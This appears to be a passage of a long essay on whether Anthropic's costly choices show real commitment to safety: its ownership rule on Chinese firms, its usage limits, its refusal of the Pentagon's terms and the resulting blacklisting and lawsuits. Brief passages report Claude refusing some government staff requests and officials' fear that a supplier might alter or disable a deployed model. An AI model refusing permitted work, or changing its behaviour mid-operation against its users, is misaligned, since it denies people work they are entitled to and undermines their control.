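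Anthropic got more of what it wanted on policy. It argued in its February disclosure that chip exports should be restricted because copying at this scale requires advanced chips. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The joint advisory followed in September. OpenAI and Google were making the same complaint, so the change can't be credited to Anthropic alone, and the ownership rule probably contributed less to it than the disclosures did.

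### What competitors did

Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that restricted sales to Chinese-controlled firms. If he was right, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had no comparable ownership rule seven weeks after Anthropic introduced its own. His statement is the latest firm evidence, and it doesn't cover any rules they may have adopted in 2026.

OpenAI and Google also exclude users in China. The Financial Times noted in 2025 that people there could use ChatGPT or Gemini only through a VPN, which broke the companies' terms. OpenAI seems to have enforced its ban less strictly than Anthropic. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method, but that Claude users who take the same precautions are often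 suspended without warning.

OpenAI had much the same commercial reason as Anthropic to adopt an ownership rule. Early in 2025 it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had improperly used its models to train R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. If preventing such copying clearly made an ownership rule profitable, OpenAI should have wanted one too. It apparently had none by October, which suggests the rule was not an easy way to make money. In the signalling model, this means F was probably larger than B for OpenAI.

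The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because OpenAI may have had more Chinese-controlled customers to lose, or less to gain from a reputation for toughness on China. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and some of them may prefer a supplier that avoids dealing with Chinese firms.

### Safety or geopolitics

Anthropic argues that the rule is part of safety. A laboratory that copies Claude gets its abilities without the safeguards that stop it from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An authoritarian government with access to Claude can use it against its own population, however well the model behaves. The September 2026 disclosures lend some support to the second worry. One user, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, asked what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour in surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu, and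 Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau also reached Claude through DeepSeek without knowing it.

The same disclosures show that the policy excludes a lot of harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses.

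A less friendly reading is that the rule reflects a preference about which country should lead. Anthropic's own words offer plenty of support for this. The executive who briefed the Financial Times spoke of "US leadership in AI", and the announcement says that AI should serve American and allied strategic interests. The rule also depends on where a company's owners are based, whatever the company does with Claude, so it excludes a Chinese-owned toy maker in Singapore. Yet Anthropic has been willing to take investment from Gulf states, which are not democracies either.

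Chinese critics go further and see plain commercial self-interest. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly. Tian is not a neutral source, since he used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations. But his suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic listed competition with American firms among its reasons.

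The safety and geopolitical readings are compatible, and Amodei probably believes both. He has long argued for export controls on chips, which bring Anthropic no direct revenue. The rule is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about keeping AI from the Chinese state and would give up something like $100 million to $200 million a year to do so. Leaders could care about this and still be careless with their own company's models.

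Some critics think the policy makes the world less safe by fueling an AI race. The columnist Alex Lo (2026) made a related point about the US order of June 2026 in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, arguing that cutting foreigners off from Claude draws their attention to China's open-source alternatives. The ownership rule could have a similar effect, since a Chinese company that can't buy Claude has more reason to build or fund a substitute.

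Anthropic could answer that the race was already under way and that a larger American lead leaves more time for safety work. This is a serious argument, but it is in tension with Amodei's account of 2022, when he held Claude back for fear of starting a race. By October 2025 he was citing his support for expanding the country's energy supply "in order to win the AI race". Both positions can be sincere, because someone who wants to avoid a race can still want the more careful side to win once it has begun. But a lead leaves more time for safety work only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down, and refusing Chinese customers never required Anthropic to do that.

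## Weapons and surveillance limits at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's ownership rule excluded customers because of who controlled them. Anthropic also forbids certain uses of Claude, and its best-known limits are the two it insisted on in its work for the US military. OpenAI and Google published limits too, but later removed them. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded much the same terms from all three companies, so the rivals' answers give some idea of what a reputation-seeking firm would have done in Anthropic's place.

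### What Anthropic's policy forbids

The table compares three versions of Anthropic's rules for customers: the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the *Usage Policy* (2024) and the current *Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

| | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, marketing, helping to distribute or "utilizing" weapons | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons | No developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons; no software for targeting, fire control or engagement; no arming of drones |
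| Surveillance | Businesses may not covertly track people or use Claude for facial recognition, battlefield management or predictive policing | Much the same list, now for all users | No tracking of people without their consent, whether live or from data already collected; the earlier list remains |
| Law enforcement | No use, except for back-office work and some data analysis, such as locating missing persons | The same, with slightly different exceptions | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence; no monitoring in investigations |
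| Governments | No special provision | Anthropic may tailor its limits by contract | The same clause |

In June 2024, Anthropic removed the word "utilize" from its weapons rule, in the same revision that first let it write special terms for governments. The current version is stricter for ordinary customers than either earlier version. Anthropic had already tightened the rule in 2025 by naming some of the most dangerous kinds of weapon, and the news story *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* notes that it left this out of its summary of the changes. A company trying to improve its image would have had reason to advertise the change, but refusing to help people build such weapons can't have cost Anthropic many sales.

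The rules for police forces and similar agencies probably cost Anthropic more. Until 2025 it banned all law-enforcement uses except those it specifically allowed. The current policy bans a list of uses and allows others, such as legal research. Anthropic described the 2025 rewording as a clarification that did not change what was allowed. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, which summarises a Semafor story, law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy, and the refusal to allow surveillance was angering the Trump administration.

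The cost of those refusals in lost sales is unknown. But Anthropic had set this limit by 2023, long before it became the subject of a public dispute, and probably earned little credit for it for most of that time. The limit is therefore still useful evidence of how much the company's leaders care about civil liberties.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's current policy doesn't contain the phrases "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", and it is much stricter than they suggest. For example, a private drone maker can't use Claude for targeting software even if a person approves every shot. The phrases in effect describe what Anthropic still refused the Pentagon after making exceptions to its other restrictions.

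The June 2024 clause lets Anthropic relax its restrictions for a government customer if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. In *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024), the company announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. It kept its bans on the design or use of weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a risk tier defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

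By early 2026 the military was using Claude for much more, including operational planning, cyber operations and simulation. AI Spectrum India reports that Anthropic called itself the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, and that the company supports partially autonomous defence systems and lawful foreign intelligence. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had no problem with the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that its government model kept assisting the military during the conflict with Iran.

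Anthropic therefore also relaxed its limits as its military business grew, but it did so through contracts and left its public rules unchanged, so outsiders could not see the change in the policy. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes heavily redacted contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. They show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" and to exchange information with the department. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and she made no exception for Anthropic.

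Such narrow limits cost a company little revenue if the buyer doesn't want to cross them. OpenAI says the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. If that is right, the surveillance limit ruled out few sales. Anthropic lost business because it would not sign the Pentagon's wording and the government punished it for refusing.

### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

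Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the military ban without announcing it, while keeping a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI describes the 10 January revision as an effort to be clearer and doesn't mention the military.

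A spokesman, Niko Felix, also cited clarity, but said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the change left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it didn't develop weapons directly. Heidy Khlaaf, later a critic of Anthropic's safety policy, said the new text put more weight on complying with the law than on safety. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over much the same distinction. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban, so the ban may never have restricted much in practice.

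Google gave up Pentagon work before it made its pledge. In 2018 several employees resigned over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the work, according to Fortune (2026). Google then promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025).

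On 30 January 2025, Google's list of "Applications we will not pursue" still included weapons and surveillance (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google deleted the list on 4 February. Fortune (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The old pledge had ruled out only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

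In the terms used earlier, Google sank a cost when it left Maven and tied its hands when it published the pledge in 2018. The pledge held for more than six years, but by 2025 Google evidently expected to lose less by breaking it than by keeping it. By then its leaders faced different competitors, a different government and perhaps a less powerful workforce. Anthropic could likewise abandon a limit that it defends today.

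### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave each of the four companies a contract worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A Pentagon memo from January 2026, quoted by the blog longform.social, called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official was confident OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use", as xAI apparently had, but that people familiar with the talks thought this was less certain.

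OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, a few hours after the government moved to blacklist Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes how this made observers suspicious. They reasoned that if Hegseth would not concede these protections to Anthropic, the ones he gave OpenAI must be weaker.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints the main clauses:

- The department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes".
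- The system will not control autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".
- Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with a list of existing statutes and directives.

Critics called these terms vague, and on 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about how far it would cooperate with the government.

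Google followed in late April, amending its $200 million contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time management did not give way. DW reported that days later the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, but left out Anthropic.

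Google and OpenAI also turned down some military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. OpenAI limited its own bid to translating spoken commands, excluding drone control and target selection. Google's withdrawal became public only two months later, so the company probably didn't withdraw to win public approval.

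### OpenAI's claim of equivalent protection

OpenAI says that it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions, and that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. The published wording supports this claim better for surveillance than for weapons.

The surveillance amendment is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it isn't confined to mass surveillance. It also covers purchased data, which agencies can often obtain without a warrant. But "intentionally", "deliberate" and "consistent with applicable laws" are open to interpretation. For example, an agency might incidentally collect Americans' messages while lawfully watching foreigners, and then use the system to analyse those messages.

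The weapons clause is much weaker. It applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI says its contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but the clauses it published don't clearly do this. They give a date for the directive only in a sentence about testing.

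OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons, which it believes would need a model on board. The restriction is a real obstacle because an enemy can jam a drone's connection, but it doesn't rule out a weapon that takes its instructions from a cloud model over a working link.

Under OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (2026), targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and humans need not approve each action if they have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A commander could apparently approve attacks on vehicles in a certain valley for six hours and let the system pick which ones to hit. Anthropic's limit on weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved seems to rule this out.

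OpenAI has the better case on enforcement. It says it keeps control of its safety systems, runs classifiers to check for violations and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. Mowshowitz could not establish how much of Anthropic's protection came from its contract. OpenAI may have promised less than Anthropic wanted but given itself a better way to check that the Pentagon kept to the terms.

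There is less published evidence about Google. A spokesperson said the company still opposed surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which leaves open how much oversight is appropriate.

The underlying disagreement was about who decides which uses are allowed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, describes correspondence between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, that emerged in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Amodei held to the same two limits in private as in public, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more, whereas OpenAI's original clauses mostly restate what the law already requires.

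### Rivals as a comparison group

Of the four frontier developers that faced the demand, only Anthropic refused. If the other three were all reputation-seeking firms, Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance that another such firm would refuse. This standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome to those observed, so three acceptances and no refusals give a one-in-five chance. If a committed firm would refuse with 80% probability, an observer who was initially 50% confident in Anthropic's commitment should now be 80% confident (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2)).

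That figure is probably too high. The three companies could see each other's decisions, and if those decisions count as a single case, the chance of refusal becomes one in three and confidence rises only to about 71%. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses and recruits people who worry about AI, so it could expect more goodwill from refusing than its rivals. If a reputation-seeking firm with Anthropic's customers and staff would have refused 60% of the time, the observer's confidence should be only 57%.

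The companies also had different things at stake. Google could easily have given up $200 million, but it sells many other services to the government and has been fighting antitrust suits from the Justice Department. OpenAI and Google made their final decisions after Anthropic's punishment had begun, when refusing must have looked more dangerous than it had to Amodei the day before, so their acceptance is weaker evidence of what they would have done in his position. Anthropic was the only one of the four with a model already running on classified networks, so it risked losing existing business, while the others stood to gain new business.

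It is also possible that OpenAI's leaders care about these limits and thought their safeguards were good enough. In that case, a committed firm could also sign, so refusing would be weaker evidence of commitment. If a committed firm had a one-in-two chance of refusing and a reputation-seeking firm still had a one-in-five chance, confidence would again be about 71%.

The comparison therefore moderately favours Anthropic. It suggests that holding out was not the obvious commercial choice, although Anthropic held out over only two narrow uses of AI and was willing to do most of what the military asked.

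| Late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule on weapons | Bans designing, making and testing them, and software to operate them | Bans developing, buying and using them, but may grant exceptions case by case | No specific pledge since February 2025 |
| Public rule on surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent | Bans unauthorised monitoring of individuals and, in government work, mass domestic surveillance | No specific pledge since February 2025 |
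| Government work | May relax its rules by contract | Requires its approval for national security and intelligence work and, since 20 November 2026, for law enforcement | Promises appropriate human oversight |
| Pentagon's "lawful use" terms | Refused; insists on limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Accepted, with clauses on surveillance and human control | Accepted |
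| Standing with the Pentagon | Blacklisted; won in a district court in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, Defense News reported | Has a classified-network agreement | Has a classified-network agreement |

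## What refusing the Pentagon's terms cost

The Pentagon contract that Anthropic put at risk in February 2026 was worth at most $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion run rate the company announced that month. Less than two weeks after the refusal, Anthropic's executives told a court that the dispute could cost several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Most of the difference between the contract's value and that estimate came from the government's actions after the refusal.

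### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the relationship went well for most of that time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her August 2026 order. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The $200 million agreement followed in July 2025. A month later, Anthropic announced a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to supply Claude to all three branches.

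The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two limits. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

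On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

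The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The department can make its argument without claiming that Anthropic is disloyal. Commanders who plan around a supplier's model need to know that it will work when they use it, and the public can hold a president, but not a software company, to account for a lawful operation. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon. He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

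Some past incidents gave the department grounds for concern. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had since assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but an officer planning the next operation might still have preferred a supplier that didn't raise such questions.

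Amodei conceded much of the principle, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it was free to choose contractors who shared its vision. Anthropic claimed only the right to set terms for its own product, and buyers were free to decline those terms. Lin agreed that the department could pick whichever AI supplier it liked. On that view, the Pentagon's argument is a good reason to end the contract but a much weaker reason to stop others from dealing with Anthropic.

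The designation needed a finding that Claude itself was a security risk. Michael argued for one in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government's lawyers eventually accepted that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. The department tests every version before using it, but nobody can fully inspect how such a model works, and two appeal judges later found the concern reasonable. According to Defense News, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

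### Forecasts under oath

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and three executives filed sworn declarations about the damage. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of the declarations. In the table, annual recurring revenue means income from continuing contracts, expressed as a yearly rate.

| Executive | What was at risk | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | 2026 revenue from work for the Defense Department | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
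| Krishna Rao | Revenue from defence contractors and others who depend on the department | 50% to 100% of it |
| Krishna Rao | 2026 revenue across the whole business | Multiple billions of dollars |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy | All public-sector annual recurring revenue expected in 2026 | More than $500 million |
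| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | Expected sales through the partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work | More than $100 million |
| Paul Smith | Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million in total |
| Paul Smith | A paused contract | $15 million |
| Paul Smith | A financial technology firm's contract, cut from $10 million to $5 million | $5 million |

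Several of these amounts overlap, so adding up the column would double-count some of the money. Smith also said more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told the court that a drug company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months.

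Rao explained in his declaration, much of which appears in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, that Anthropic's losses depended on how customers interpreted the government's orders. Anthropic stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if contractors thought they had only to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, and far more if they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their federal contracts. His estimate of multiple billions accounted for how likely each kind of customer was to take the broader view.

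Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had taken in a little over $5 billion of revenue in its entire history and had raised more than $60 billion in outside capital. He feared that losing customers would scare off investors, and that the resulting trouble raising money would drive away more customers.

Anthropic was seeking an urgent court order, so it had to show harm that damages paid later could not repair. Its executives therefore had a strong incentive to describe the worst outcome they could honestly defend. The day after filing, Mongan used the loss figures to argue for an earlier hearing, and Lin moved it from 3 April to 24 March.

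Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. As in his CBS interview, he was describing the designation's legal scope, while Rao was estimating what frightened customers might do.

The individual deals are better evidence than the forecasts because those customers had already acted. Smith's four examples total about $300 million. Some of the interrupted negotiations may have resumed later, which would make that total too high. But it covers only the first ten days after the president's order and only the cases Smith chose to mention.

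### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, it had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
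| Main ruling | 27 August: found unlawful retaliation | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin's March injunction also suspended the president's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to another supplier, so it protected Anthropic's other sales much more than its sales to the military.

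In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, so it has remained in effect since March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

In August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an "adversary" in Section 3252, which concerns sabotage, and that Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis. Officials had drawn up their justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and she treated Michael's "very close" email as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

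Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the other statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the department considered essential, not to the company's views on AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

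Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

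### The forecasts against 2026 revenue

Anthropic's run rate had passed $19 billion by early March, according to Crypto News Navigator. If "multiple billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion, Rao was warning of a loss of 11% to 26% of a year's revenue at that rate. The same loss would be only 6% to 15% of the $33.3 billion Anthropic later reported for the first nine months of 2026.

The company's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $11.6 billion and then $17 billion. Government lawyers cited its growth as a sign that the designation had done no real damage. The District Court gave this argument little weight because the growth they cited came after Lin had suspended the measures. Rao's forecast had assumed that the measures would stay in force.

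Even without the injunction, growth would be poor evidence of what the dispute cost, because it compares one quarter with the quarter before, not with what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. Suppose the dispute cost Anthropic $2 billion over the second and third quarters. Revenue would otherwise have been $30.6 billion, not $28.6 billion, but growth was so steep that nobody would have noticed the missing 7%.

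The results show that the spiral of departing customers and investors Rao described did not happen. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market listing in November, even though the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the designations two months earlier. But investors might have been less willing to invest if Lin had not suspended the president's order and the wider ban.

Defense News reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of that figure. A month earlier, Lin still described the billions as a loss the company could face if the measures took full effect. The September claim may mostly restate the March forecast as a loss that had already happened.

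If Anthropic lost $150 million a year of Defense Department business, Ramasamy's figure, from the beginning of March, the loss for 2026 would be $125 million. If half of the $300 million in Smith's examples also fell through within the year, the total would be $275 million, or less than 1% of nine months' revenue. The true figure could be several times higher, since this rough estimate leaves out contractors who dropped Claude without saying why and customers who never got in touch. It also leaves out business Anthropic won instead, which was easy to find that spring because the company had more demand than it could serve.

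Even the loss of the Pentagon's own contracts is uncertain. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the department cancelled them, but the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Officials did keep using Anthropic's products. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos. Anthropic may have earned little from this, since it was offering national security customers free help in securing critical software. It had also promised the military its models at a nominal price for as long as the transition took.

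Some of the damage may not have shown up yet. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that it may suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But Microsoft told Lin in March that removing Claude would be expensive for government suppliers and that some might find no substitute. Microsoft owns part of Anthropic, but if it was right, many contractors will be slow to leave.

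The largest loss may come after 2026. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January, and that the company had expected the business to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. One month of growth is a weak basis for that projection, but OpenAI and Google can now establish themselves on classified networks, where Anthropic previously had no competitors.

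### What Anthropic risked and what the government added

Amodei knowingly risked Anthropic's business with the Pentagon by refusing. The wider losses depended on further decisions by other people. According to a post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used security statute.

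| Possible loss | Whose decision caused it | Had Hegseth threatened it before the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own contracts | Anthropic's, to refuse the terms, and Hegseth's, to insist on them | Yes |
| Claude's use in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Hegseth's | Yes |
| Sales to other federal agencies | Trump's | Yes |
| Contractors' business unrelated to the military | Hegseth's | Yes, in general terms |
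| Sales to banks, drug companies and others with no military work | The customers', out of fear or caution | No |

Most of these losses cannot have been a complete surprise to Anthropic, since Hegseth's warning on 24 February covered other federal agencies and anyone affiliated with his department. A company that refuses after such a warning accepts some risk of the penalty, even if a court later finds the penalty illegal.

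The two courts disagree about which of Anthropic's actions led to the punishment. If Lin is right that officials were retaliating for public criticism, Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract by refusing quietly. In that case, speaking out increased its losses but also earned it public credit that a private refusal could not have. If the appeals judges are right, the refusal alone would have led to the designation they reviewed, regardless of what Anthropic said publicly.

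Anthropic also probably could not have kept the dispute quiet. Newspapers had been covering it since January, and Hegseth had publicly dismissed AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei had complained to Michael about officials' public remarks.

### What Amodei could have expected

Amodei listed the government's threats in his statement of 26 February and said they did not change Anthropic's position. He could expect to lose the contract unless Hegseth relented, because the January order had made the disputed clause compulsory. The other penalties were much harder to predict.

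There were reasons to think Hegseth was bluffing. Amodei pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, since the supply-chain label would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential. No American company had ever received the supply-chain label. The legal basis was also weak enough that two lawyers later dismissed the designation as "political theater" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*).

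A calculation with invented probabilities roughly illustrates the stakes. Suppose Amodei saw a 50% chance of losing $300 million in Pentagon-related sales over the year, a 20% chance of a full blacklisting that would cost $3 billion, and a 30% chance of a late compromise that cost nothing. The expected loss would have been $150 million plus $600 million, or $750 million, about 5% of the run rate at the time. If he had instead put the chance of a full blacklisting at 5% and a compromise at 45%, the expected loss would have been $300 million.

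Both estimates of lost revenue exceed the contract's maximum value. The expected net cost would have been lower than the lost revenue, and public sympathy might reduce it further. Even so, refusing the Pentagon's terms was probably a bigger financial risk than the ownership rule, which Anthropic expected to cost $100 million to $300 million in revenue. The loss was also less predictable, because the company could not limit it after refusing.

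Anthropic's conduct after 27 February may be better evidence of its commitment to safety than the refusal itself, because by then it knew the threats were real. On 5 March, the day after the formal letter arrived, Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked message to his staff about the dispute. He also said Anthropic was still discussing ways to serve the department within its two limits. The apology was a minor concession, and he kept the limits that had led to the blacklisting.

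Three weeks later, Lin suspended most of the measures, which left Anthropic with much less to lose by holding out. The four weeks between the president's order and the injunction are therefore the most informative. During that time, Anthropic faced all the penalties, had no assurance that a court would help, and was still negotiating with an official who said a deal was close.

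## Keeping advertisements out of Claude

On 4 February 2026, three weeks before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertisements on any plan, free or paid. Anthropic had never earned advertising income, it turned away no existing customer, and nobody threatened to punish it. The best way to estimate the revenue it gave up is to look at what OpenAI now earns from advertisements in ChatGPT.

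### What the pledge rules out

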